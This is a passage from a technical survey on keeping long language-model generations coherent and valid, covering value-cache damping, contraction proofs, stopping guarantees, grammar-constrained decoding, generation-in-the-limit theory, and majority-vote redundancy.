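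These averages barely reflect factual consistency. One of the samples with ordinary entropy describes a television quiz show that "debuted on August 13, 2014", and then an official showcase "the following evening on August 19". A single wrong number hardly changes the average surprisal of a long text, and finding this one requires comparing the two dates.

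## Stabilising the model's internal state

Sampling rules and entropy corrections change how a model picks its next token, but repetitive or mistaken text it has already written stays in its context. Some researchers therefore try to stabilise what the model computes from that text. They use methods from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft on course. Control theory defines stability exactly and has established ways to prove it, but a system can be stable in an undesirable state.

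### The value cache and two kinds of stability

For every token, each layer of a transformer computes two vectors (lists of numbers), a key and a value. When the model predicts the next token, attention compares the current position with the stored keys and turns the matches into weights w that add up to 1. It then averages the stored values v with those weights:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

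The stored values form the value cache. Each new token adds to the cache and leaves the older vectors unchanged. After a model has repeated a sentence for 500 tokens, 500 of the vectors in this average come from the repetition.

A system is contracting if each step brings any two of its states closer together:

distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ λ × distance(x, y), with λ < 1

Here F is the rule that turns one state into the next. With λ = 0.9, the effect of a disturbance shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten steps and to 0.003% after a hundred.

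A Lyapunov function measures how far a single state is from a target. It gives each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and which falls at every step. In a strong form, it falls by at least a fixed proportion:

V(F(x)) ≤ λ × V(x)

For a marble in a bowl, V can be the marble's energy, which friction drains until the marble rests at the bottom. Finding such a function proves that the system returns to its target, so there is no need to follow every path it might take.

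Neither property ensures that the model settles into a good state. Two runs that get stuck in the same loop converge on the same text, but this convergence is useless. A guarantee for text would have to apply to the text itself, shrinking the differences that errors cause while preserving those that come from the task. *Entropic-Time Inference* (Kiruluta, 2026) gives a contraction proof for a rule that adjusts the sampling temperature, but the proof covers only the temperature, and the published rule raises the temperature when entropy is already too high.

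### Damping the directions that persist

In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) attribute repetition to too much convergence. They use "mode collapse" for both exact loops and a gradual loss of variety, and argue that in both cases the model's internal state becomes confined to a small part of the space available to it.

They illustrate this with a point that moves around a plane. Each step pulls it to the left or to the right, and the odds depend on where it has been. If m is its average horizontal position so far and β is a temperature, the odds of a pull to the right are

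e^(2m/β) to 1.

With m = 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 2 and 55 to 1 at 0.5. In the simulation, the point wandered over the whole plane at temperatures of 1 and 2, but at 0.5 it stayed in one half. Shrinking m by one part in 10,000 at every step was enough to let it leave that half. Du and Tanaka-Ishii say that the toy model only illustrates self-reinforcement and that they have not derived it from a transformer.

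To detect collapse in a real model, they record the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens at each step and treat them as one point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. They then count the share of pairs of points closer together than some distance r. If this share grows in proportion to r^d, the exponent d is the correlation dimension. Doubling r doubles the share for points along a line (d = 1) and quadruples it for points spread over a flat sheet (d = 2). In a loop, the same few points keep recurring, so many pairs are almost zero distance apart. Increasing r then adds few new pairs, and d falls.

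They count a run as collapsed if its dimension is 8 or lower. At a dimension of 8, increasing r from 500 to 1,200, the range they use, multiplies the share of close pairs by about 1,100.

The measure also responds to repetition that an exact-loop test misses, as in their example of a passage on Heidegger that reuses the same sentence pattern and changes only the concept it describes. In another experiment, they continuously adjusted the temperature to keep the entropy per token constant. Exact loops were less common when the entropy was held at 2.0, but the correlation dimension still fell as the text grew, which confirms that steady entropy is not enough to keep text varied.

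Their remedy, Reinforced Mode Regulation (RMR), looks for directions in the value cache along which the vectors change unusually slowly. It finds them by solving an eigenvalue problem,

Σ_Δ u = μ Σ u,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the value vectors and Σ_Δ is the covariance between each vector and the next, made symmetric. The solution u is a direction, and μ is the correlation between successive vectors along it. If a deviation shrinks by the factor μ with each token, a direction with μ = 0.8 retains 11% of the deviation after ten tokens, and one with μ = 0.99 retains 90%.

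RMR acts on at most eight directions at a time, each with μ above 0.8. It removes about 70% of the newest vectors' component along each direction, and the correction halves in strength for every 138 tokens further back. Applying the correction once every ten tokens is enough. RMR does not change the keys, because that would alter which tokens the model attends to.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii chose the threshold by looking at a healthy run, in which the leading direction had a μ close to 1 in most layers and the other directions mostly had values between 0.5 and 0.8. RMR therefore intervenes in healthy text too. In a run that collapsed, the leading μ rose further in some layers while the second fell towards zero, leaving one direction dominant.

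In the main tests, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, continued a text on Heidegger from its first 1,000 tokens. The table shows the share of runs that did not collapse.

| Setting | Tokens generated | Standard sampling | With RMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy held at 1.0 | 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 4,000 | 6% | 99% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 4,000 | 55% | – |

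Damping the same number of randomly chosen directions worked less well, so the choice of directions matters. However, raising the temperature to 1.2 achieved about half the improvement at 4,000 tokens and needs no access to the model's internals.

These reliability figures are measurements. No theorem shows that text stays varied when μ stays below 0.8. Even the rule that μ cannot exceed 1 holds only if the statistics of the value vectors stay constant over time, and they change during a collapsing run.

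The main measure of success, the correlation dimension, is also Du and Tanaka-Ishii's own diagnostic, with a cutoff that they chose. It is calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, and RMR changes the vectors from which the model computes those probabilities. An intervention could therefore raise the score by making the predictions more varied without making the text better. Exact loops became more common in the same conditions that lowered the dimension, which supports the diagnostic, but this was under standard sampling.

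They also asked two language models to rate the texts that had not collapsed, and found no significant difference between RMR and standard sampling. For new information, GPT-5-mini gave the 4,000-token RMR texts an average of 2.8 out of 10, where its instructions described a score of 3 as "minimal advancement". DeepSeek-R1-14B gave the same texts 6.4. By GPT-5-mini's ratings, then, a text can avoid collapse and still add little new information.

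On 60 texts from the same collection, RMR kept the average dimension higher in most cases, and it also helped two instruction-tuned models. Du and Tanaka-Ishii have not yet tested it on dialogue, code or reasoning. Those tests matter because the model's internal state should also retain the task. The threshold is meant to leave topic and style undamped, but nobody has checked whether the damping weakens an instruction that the model read thousands of tokens earlier.

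### Contraction with noise

Since sampling adds new randomness at every step, two runs cannot keep getting closer for ever. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, uses a version of contraction that allows for this. If d_t is the expected distance between two runs at step t, the condition is

d_(t+1) ≤ λd_t + ε,

where λ is below 1 and ε is the separation that each step can add. Applying the inequality t times gives

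d_t ≤ λ^t d₀ + ε(1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1)).

The first term vanishes as t grows, and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − λ). The bound on the expected distance therefore approaches ε/(1 − λ), whatever the starting distance. With λ = 0.34 and ε = 0.40, two runs that start 1.2 apart have an expected distance of at most 0.81 after one step, 0.67 after two and 0.63 after three, with a limit of 0.61.

As Horváth says, the theorem is older than language models. It has the form a guarantee of resilience would need. If someone proved it for the distance between a run and sound output, it would give both the speed of recovery and a limit on the average damage while noise continues.

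Horváth's experiment instead measured the average distance between pairs of runs. Nine small models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, each continued 1,000 prompts for 1,000 tokens at nine temperatures. Every ten tokens, he recorded the vector in the model's second-to-last layer and scaled it to length 1. He then fitted λ and ε to the average distance between these vectors. In his example, the distance fell at first and then fluctuated around a level well above zero. The values of 0.34 and 0.40 above are averages for Qwen2.5-3B at low temperatures.

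However, the paired runs came from different prompts. If one prompt is about climate and another about economics, the runs should stay apart, so a shrinking distance between them doesn't show recovery from an error. It might even mean that both are drifting off topic. Horváth also swapped two words in each prompt and followed the altered runs, which is closer to a test of resilience. But he used those runs for a separate measure of sensitivity, whose calculation already includes the fitted ε.

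He cautions that the predicted and observed distances agree almost automatically. Most of each run takes place after the distance has levelled off, and a least-squares line passes through the average of its data, so the formula ε/(1 − λ) reproduces the level that went into it. Because most of the data comes from this later stage, λ mostly reflects how the later fluctuations follow one another rather than how fast the runs first approached each other. Even under greedy decoding, which has no randomness, the fitted ε is above zero because the prompts differ.

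The level at which the distance settles depends partly on how a model arranges its vectors. GPT-2's runs stayed within about 0.26 of each other, which fits earlier findings that most vectors in its upper layers point in nearly the same direction. In a parallel experiment with image generators, the distance levelled off near 1.3, while unrelated directions in such a space are about 1.41 apart. Horváth measured how internal states move but not repetition or any other property of the output, so his results do not show whether contraction helps or harms the text.

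### When contraction means forgetting

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) identifies contraction as the cause of failure. If the correct conclusion is yes in one version of a run and no in another, but every step brings their internal states closer together, the difference between yes and no eventually disappears. Contraction can therefore erase the instructions as well as disturbances.

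Liao's theorem concerns the "decision advantage" ρ, which is how much better than a coin toss an ideal observer could infer the correct conclusion from the model's state. It is 1 if the observer is always right and 0 if the state is no help. The theorem assumes that every step multiplies the distinguishability of any two distributions over states by at most λ, with λ below 1. After L steps,

ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀λ^L,

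so ρ falls below a chosen threshold τ by the critical length

L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / ln(1/λ).

With ρ₀ = 1, τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.999, the critical length is about 2,300 steps. The proof is short and correct, given the assumption. Liao says he has not derived the assumption from how transformers work, but he still concludes that a single uninterrupted run must eventually become unstable.

The assumption fails while the instructions remain in the context. If the state is the whole text so far, two runs with different prompts differ at every later step, because generation only adds tokens at the end. An ideal observer can always tell them apart by reading the beginning, so their distinguishability stays at its maximum and λ is exactly 1.

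The model predicts each token from a single vector of limited size, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this vector almost surely identifies the entire context. A transformer with smooth components is a real-analytic function of its parameters. For any two different prompts, the difference between their final vectors is therefore either zero for all parameter settings or zero only on a set of settings that random initialisation has zero probability of selecting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing a setting in which the vectors differ, and they show that training by gradient descent does not move a model into the zero-probability set. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

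That result allows for exceptions, such as rounding the numbers coarsely to save memory. A model can also fail to use information that its state contains. This kind of forgetting certainly happens, but Liao's ideal observer would not forget in this way, so a theorem about it would need a different definition and a different assumption.

With a sliding window, the prompt's influence does eventually disappear, and Zekri and colleagues put a bound on how fast. After n steps with a window of K tokens, the chance of finding any particular text in the window differs from its long-run value by at most

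(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε here is the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in K steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, ε is at most 10^−4699, because at every step some token has a probability of 1 in 50,000 or less. With so small an ε, the bound gives no useful idea of when the influence ends.

Liao's theorem does point to a real trade-off between limiting noise and preserving the goal. Suppose a system stores its goal as a number that starts at 1, and every step adds noise of about 0.01. If nothing else changes the number, the typical error grows to 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. If each step also multiplies the number by 0.99, the typical error from noise stays below about 0.07, but the goal itself shrinks to 0.37 after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000.

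Digital memory avoids this by pulling each stored number towards the nearest allowed value, such as 0 or 1. This removes small errors and keeps different values apart, unless a single disturbance is large enough to flip one value into another. The contraction happens only around each stored value, whereas Liao assumes it between every pair of states. Text has the same advantage as digital memory, because an instruction made of tokens does not fade while it stays in the context.

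Experiments also provide evidence against inevitable decline. Liao describes a test in which each step allows only one next step, but reports no results. Sinha and colleagues used a similar running-sum task, and the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers in the record were correct.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in conversations of up to ten turns. The tested models played customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn, the study compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal and the same conversation. The gap fluctuated around a steady level and did not keep growing. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, though in some cases drift resumed afterwards.

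Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that pulls the model back. They fit the change in the gap from one turn to the next as a + bD, where D is the current gap, and take a negative b as evidence of the force. But gaps that varied at random around a fixed average, with no memory, would also give a negative b, of about −1. Their theoretical bound also turns negative when reminders outweigh the noise, which is impossible for a bound on a distance. The data do show that drift need not grow over ten turns and that reminders help, but they provide little evidence about drift over a thousand turns.

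### Dividing a run into segments

Liao proposes dividing a run into segments shorter than L*, with a reset between them that consolidates the state. Under his assumptions, whether this works depends on where the reset gets its information. If the model writes a summary using only its current state, the summary cannot contain more information about the goal than that state did. With λ = 0.999, a segment of 1,000 steps reduces the decision advantage to at most 37% of its starting value. After ten segments linked only by such summaries, it is at most 0.005%, the same bound as for an uninterrupted run of 10,000 steps. If the program restores the original instructions at each reset, every segment starts with the full decision advantage.

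Restoring the instructions does not check the work, though, so a wrong intermediate result can still pass from one segment to the next even if the goal is stated clearly.

Liao's synthetic experiment includes such a check. An agent must guess a sequence of moves, and a single wrong move ends the attempt. With four possible moves and 20 steps, a random guesser needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. If landmarks confirm each block of five moves, it needs about 4,100. Dividing the task helps greatly, but the benefit comes from the landmarks, and the experiment does not involve a language model.

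His other experiment used Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in TextWorld, a text-based game. Agents with periodic resets explored more of the game and moved back and forth less. They also avoided repeating moves within a segment, which directly improves both measures. He stored each model's answer for a given room and set of available moves, and reused it whenever that situation recurred. The answers therefore could not get worse as a run grew longer, so the test cannot show that resets counter the decline the theorem predicts.

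### Keeping a score above a margin

A different kind of guarantee leaves most of the state free and keeps one number out of a forbidden range. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, do this for toxicity. Their quantity is the clearance

h = γ − toxicity score,

where γ is the highest acceptable score. Earlier methods kept h from falling below zero but allowed it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues keep it above a positive margin ε, using a barrier Lyapunov function such as

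V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)).

V grows without limit as h falls towards the margin ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 when h is 0.3, 2.4 when h is 0.11 and 4.6 when h is 0.101. If a controller keeps V finite, h never reaches ε.

The controller changes the representation of the first token, which influences the last token through attention. At each moment, it makes the smallest change that satisfies an inequality on how the clearance h changes over time. This makes the excess in V shrink exponentially whenever h is below a target level. The theorem guarantees that h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

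The guarantee applies only to prompts that pass a check before generation begins. The clearance must start above the margin. Its initial rate of change must also be acceptable, because the controller cannot alter that rate instantly. In the paper's example, with a target of 0.3, a prompt with a clearance of 0.2 qualifies only if the clearance is already rising by at least 0.115 per unit of time. The paper gives no method for handling prompts that fail the check.

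For a trained model, someone would also have to certify several assumptions throughout the region of states in which the system operates:

- The toxicity score must be a smooth function. If the real classifier is not smooth, a smooth substitute can take its place, with a wider margin to cover the difference between them.
- Changes to the first token must be able to push the last token's representation in every direction. This holds for almost all parameter settings at any one state, but a particular model needs a check across the whole region.
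- The score must never be flat, since the controller would then have nothing to push against.

The controller must also be free to make changes of any size, because the necessary change may grow as the system approaches a state in which the first token has no influence on the clearance. If the system reaches such a state, the algorithm checks whether the inequality holds without intervention. If the inequality holds, the algorithm passes the original input through, although this branch carries no guarantee. Otherwise, the algorithm reports that no certificate is available.

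Singh and colleagues tested the method on a toy transformer with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method. No trial crossed the limit, but 1.3% breached the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that these breaches occurred because the simulation updated the controller at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous control. The method used 56 times as much control effort on average as the earlier one. Under a moderate adversarial disturbance, 42% of trials breached the margin. The researchers make no claim about deployed language models.

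Even a complete certificate would guarantee little about a long run, because "time" in this theorem means depth in the network, from the first layer to the last, while the model processes a fixed set of tokens. Each time the model adds a token to the text, the process starts again from a new state, which must itself pass the initial check, and the theorem does not ensure that it will. Using the method for coherence would also require a smooth score that measures coherence, because a toxicity score does not penalise a model for repeating one harmless sentence forever.

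## Output that always ends and always obeys a formal rule

Some properties narrower than coherence have exact definitions, such as whether a text ends and whether it fits a given format. Researchers have proved guarantees about such properties that hold for text of any length, although a text can end and fit its format and still be useless.

### Stopping probabilities

A model ends its text by drawing a special end token. If pᵢ is the probability of drawing it at step i, the probability that the text continues past step n is again the survival product S(n). If every pᵢ is below 1, the text therefore has a positive probability of never ending exactly when the sum of the pᵢ is finite.

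Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, describe a small network that ends its text at each step with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1), where t is the number of tokens already written. That is 50% at the first step, 27% at the second, 12% at the third and 4.7% at the fourth. The probability never reaches zero, but only about 70% of texts ever end. A text that gets past the tenth step has about a one in 14,000 chance of ever ending.

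In another example from the same paper, the probabilities of stopping at each successive token are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the text ends with probability 1. But the chance of still writing after n tokens is 1/(n + 1), which falls so slowly that the average length is infinite.

Du and colleagues call a model tight if its text ends with probability 1, and they prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight under plain sampling. The vocabulary is finite, so the network's input vectors lie in a bounded region. Attention only averages vectors and the other operations are continuous, so the output vectors also lie in a bounded region, however long the text grows. The end token's logit can therefore fall below the others by only a limited amount, and its probability never drops below some positive floor ξ. The chance that the text continues past n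 steps is at most (1 − ξ)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Every other token also always has some chance of being sampled, so plain sampling cannot rule out gibberish.

The lower bound ξ on the end token's probability may be too low to be useful. If the end token's logit can fall 20 below the highest logit, ξ is at most about one in 500 million, and the theorem allows texts that average hundreds of millions of tokens.

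Decoding rules that discard some tokens at every step, such as greedy decoding and top-k, remove even this guarantee. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) call these rules incomplete in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They construct a network that is certain to end under plain sampling but always ranks the end token last. An incomplete rule discards that token every time, so the text never ends. The problem is milder in trained models. When a small GPT-2 model was trained further on Wikipedia, 38% of its greedy continuations did not end within 500 tokens.

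One repair is to keep the end token among the candidates whatever its rank. Decoding then never gives it a lower probability than the model does, so a tight model stays tight. This is not enough for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Welleck and colleagues changed the network so that the probability of ending keeps rising and is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ by step t. Once that probability passes one half, the end token is the most likely one and greedy decoding picks it. The change eliminated GPT-2's unfinished continuations but increased its perplexity on human text (e raised to the log loss) from 20.9 to 27.3.

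With ε set to 0.0025, the value used for GPT-2, the probability of the end token passes one half after about 277 tokens. The guarantee therefore works as a length limit, whether or not the text has reached its conclusion. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) lets the probability rise and fall on its way to 1 and proves that the text still ends. Neither method stops a text from repeating itself before it ends.

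Reasoning models still have trouble stopping. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a reasoning model hit its 16,000-token limit on 31% to 38% of its attempts at competition mathematics, and building a stopping signal into the model cut this to 6% to 9%. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models kept reasoning indefinitely on some prompts, while larger ones stopped much more reliably. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a Nemotron model wrote that it should ask the user for clarification, then produced about 19,500 more tokens of analysis until it reached the limit.

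A token limit is the simplest way to guarantee that text ends, since it works for any model and any sampling rule. But it can cut the text off mid-sentence. In *Stop reasons and fallback*, Anthropic advises developers to treat a response that fills the context window as truncated.

### Masking the tokens that break a format

Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format in which a record is a list of named fields between braces. A schema specifies the fields a record must have and the type of value each takes. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces such rules during generation by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero.

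Suppose a schema for receipts requires the price to be a number, and the model has so far written `{"item": "tea", "price":`. The probabilities for the next token might be as follows.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| " | 55% | no | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | yes | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | yes | 25% |
| $ | 5% | no | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of Z = 0.4, and the program divides each of their probabilities by Z. Without the mask, the model would most likely have opened a quotation mark and written the price as text, which software expecting a number would reject.

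The program finds the allowed tokens by tracking its place in the grammar, including which brackets are still open. It allows a token only if some continuation would complete a valid record, whereas truncation sampling excludes tokens for being improbable. It allows the end token only when the record is already complete, so any record that finishes with that token is valid, whatever the model, temperature or length.

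Masking also adds little time. Chavan (2026) tested five small models in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* and found that a program called XGrammar slowed generation by less than 4%. Masking can even save time, because when the grammar allows only one continuation, the program can insert it without running the model. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured speed-ups of about 50% in *JSONSchemaBench*.

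The guarantee depends on the program translating the schema correctly. Geng, Cooper and colleagues tested six programs on about 10,000 real schemas, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial programs supported the fewest schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), however, three models from Google and OpenAI failed the JSON check on 4% to 19% of a set of audio tasks, even with schema enforcement on.

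### When the tokens run out

Ordinary masks ensure that the text can still become a valid record, but they don't account for how many tokens that would take. The partial record `{"name": "Ann", "tags": ["a` needs a quotation mark, a square bracket and a brace. If each is a separate token and only three tokens remain, an ordinary mask allows another letter, which would leave too few tokens to close the record.

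Before generation starts, *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) estimates the fewest tokens needed to complete each part of the grammar. During generation, it allows a token only if the shortest completion afterwards fits within the remaining tokens. In the example, it would allow only the quotation mark. The method covers a simple class of grammars that includes JSON.

In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to all context-free grammars, the larger class used to describe most programming languages. They prove that every output their decoder returns is valid, and that it will return one whenever its initial estimate of the shortest valid output fits the budget. The decoder keeps a partial text only if it can certify a way to finish it within the budget. They also found that a larger budget alone does not solve the problem for ordinary masks, because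 the model can use the extra tokens to open new structures. A record that closes in time may still be missing much of its content.

Without such a count, a valid record may never end. Willison's *openai structured outputs* quotes a warning from Ted Sanders of OpenAI that a confused model can print technically valid output forever without closing the object. Masking can undo the tightness theorem, because it withholds the end token until every bracket has closed. For example, if a format consists only of brackets, and the model opens a new one with probability 0.6 and closes one with probability 0.4, then a text that starts with one open bracket has a 0.4/0.6 chance of ever closing them all, so one text in three never ends. A schema that limits the depth of nesting prevents this, at least under plain sampling.

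### Valid but wrong

In Chavan's tests, masking raised the share of valid records to 100% for all five models, from as low as 79%, but it did not always make the content correct. It did fix some content, such as prices that two models had written as text. But when a task required both a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, and the mask did not change this because the schema required only one action. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

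Larger models make the same kind of error. *The Structured Output Benchmark* compared 21 models, and all of them passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. A grammar also doesn't usually stop a model from repeating the same valid record.

Researchers disagree about whether masking makes answers worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier reports of losses between 10% and 30%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask is not to blame. Suppose that the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the right answer satisfies the constraint. Its probability under masking is then

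P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ),

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No Z exceeds 1, so masking can't lower the chance of the right answer.

In tests on eleven models, masks helped most when they included facts about the answer, such as its exact number of letters, with gains of up to 17.4%. The paper attributes the earlier losses mainly to differences in the prompts and formats that researchers compared. But its proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, and a mask that also covers the reasoning can help or hurt.

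*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the mask itself reduces accuracy. With the same task and schema, and a prompt that already asked for JSON, enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. These losses are consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem if the mask changed the reasoning, or if the scoring accepted badly formatted answers.

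Masking can also favour the wrong records. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of what it would write after A is valid, whereas everything it would write after B is. If the program threw away invalid records and tried again, 92% of the records it kept would begin with B. With a mask, 90% begin with A, and the mask then forces the model into continuations that together had only a 1% chance. As the theorem requires, no valid record has become less likely, but the probability taken from invalid records has gone to valid records that begin with A.

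### Generating from an unknown language

Most writing has no grammar that a program could enforce, so a model has to infer what is acceptable from examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) formalizes this as a game in which a language is any infinite set of strings. A string might be a sentence or a whole document.

An adversary secretly chooses a language K from a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates. It reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each reveal, the algorithm must produce a string of its own, and it gets no feedback on whether that string was right. The algorithm succeeds if, from some finite step onwards, everything it produces belongs to K and is new.

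Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can always identify the language K from examples alone, even for quite simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can still always generate from K, for every such list.

Suppose the candidate languages are, in order, all whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of four, the multiples of eight and so on. The adversary has chosen the even numbers and revealed 8, 24, 40 and 16. An algorithm that tries the candidates in order would stay with "all whole numbers" forever, because no example contradicts it, and would keep producing odd numbers. A smaller language that still fits the examples is safer. If the algorithm wrongly guesses "multiples of eight" and produces 32, the string is still valid because every multiple of eight is even.

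In general, the algorithm considers the first t languages at step t and keeps those that contain all the examples so far. From these it picks the last one on the list that lies inside every remaining language before it. Any language listed before K that does not contain all of K lacks some string that the adversary must eventually reveal, and that string rules the language out. There are only finitely many earlier languages, so after finitely many steps all the earlier languages that remain contain K. From then on K passes the test, so the algorithm picks either K or a later language that lies inside K, and its strings are valid.

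This guarantee of endlessly valid output needs no assumptions about probabilities. But for an infinite list, it sets no limit on how long the mistakes last, and the algorithm cannot detect when they have ended. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a fixed number of distinct examples is always enough to end them.

The theorem's requirement also applies to each string separately. If K is the set of grammatical English sentences, an algorithm could meet the requirement by generating "Day 1 was quiet", "Day 2 was quiet" and so on forever. Every sentence is valid and new, so a penalty for repeating whole sentences would never apply, but together they would not make a coherent diary.

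### The price in breadth

Because the algorithm stays safe by switching to smaller languages, it may use a smaller and smaller share of K. To measure this density, researchers list the strings of K in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first n the algorithm ever produces, as n grows. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) defines the lower density as the lowest value to which this share keeps returning in the long run.

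According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the original algorithm's output can have a lower density of zero, but a better algorithm achieves one half for every list of candidates. No algorithm can guarantee more than one half, because examples and outputs alternate, so an adversary that always reveals the earliest unused string can take every other one. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) covers an adversary that reveals only part of K. If the examples have lower density d in K, the best possible guarantee is d/2.

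An average of one half still allows large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth* also proves that, for some lists of candidates, every algorithm that eventually becomes valid must generate almost nothing from arbitrarily long stretches of K. If neighbouring strings deal with the same subject, the generator would hardly ever mention some subjects. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) calculate the best local coverage possible for each target language. They show that an algorithm that achieves it for one target may have to fall short of it for another.

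### When the output returns as data

In the original game, every example is genuine. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lets the adversary also present the algorithm's own earlier outputs as examples, including the wrong ones. Their motivation was future models that train on text from earlier models, but the game also resembles a model whose input includes its own earlier mistakes.

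Suppose K is again the even numbers and the algorithm produces 5 early on. If the adversary replays the 5, the original algorithm rules out the even numbers and falls back on all whole numbers. It can then produce odd numbers forever because of that one mistake.

An algorithm can guard against replay by ignoring any example that matches one of its earlier outputs, but it will then also ignore genuine examples that the adversary holds back until the algorithm has produced them. If it produces strings freely from the start, it might see almost no examples that it can trust. When a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language on the list, Racca and colleagues solve this with a "burn-in" phase that restricts the early outputs. Replay then does not increase the number of examples needed.

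They prove that, for any numbered list, an algorithm can still reach a point after which all its strings are valid and new. Without replay, some algorithm can always succeed after a number of distinct examples that depends only on K, not on the order of the examples, but replay makes this impossible for some lists. Replay is a greater obstacle if the algorithm has to name a whole language at each step, which is closer to releasing a new model than to writing one text. The adversary can then replay anything from any language the algorithm has named, and can prevent success even on some finite lists.

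Lasting validity is therefore possible even when wrong output is fed back in. But the proof relies on a continuing supply of genuine examples, since the adversary must still reveal every string in K. A model writing overnight gets no new examples after its prompt unless an outside source, such as a tool or a person, supplies them.

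## Voting on every step of a million-step task

Masking guarantees a format because a program can forbid every token that breaks the format's rule. Redundancy, which needs no such program, means running the same unreliable process several times and keeping the answer that most runs agree on. In 2025, a system built this way used a small language model to complete more than a million dependent steps without a mistake.

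### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, worked out how a computer can be reliable when each of its parts sometimes misfires. Take three copies of a machine, each wrong with probability η, and add a component that passes on whatever at least two of them output. If the copies fail independently, two or more are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so a 10% error rate becomes 2.8%. But the voting component is an unreliable part too. If it fails with probability ε, the error rate after the vote is

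ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error rate at a stable level above ε, about 1.03% when ε is 1%. When ε is 1/6 or more, voting cannot remove errors as fast as new ones appear, and the error rate drifts towards 50%.

The limit of 1/6 applies to the most favourable arrangement. For arbitrary circuits, von Neumann's first construction needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and it tripled the number of parts for every layer of logic. He then replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and regularly corrected the bundle so that nearly all its wires agreed. This works if the parts fail less than 1.07% of the time. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each misfiring once in 200 operations, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, but a quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

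The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which von Neumann acknowledged was a simplification. He also warned that feedback may produce a circuit that "remembers its mistakes" and perpetuates them. A language model that takes its own output as input has this kind of feedback.

### One call for every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied redundancy to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. The reasoning models of the time usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks in a single response, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

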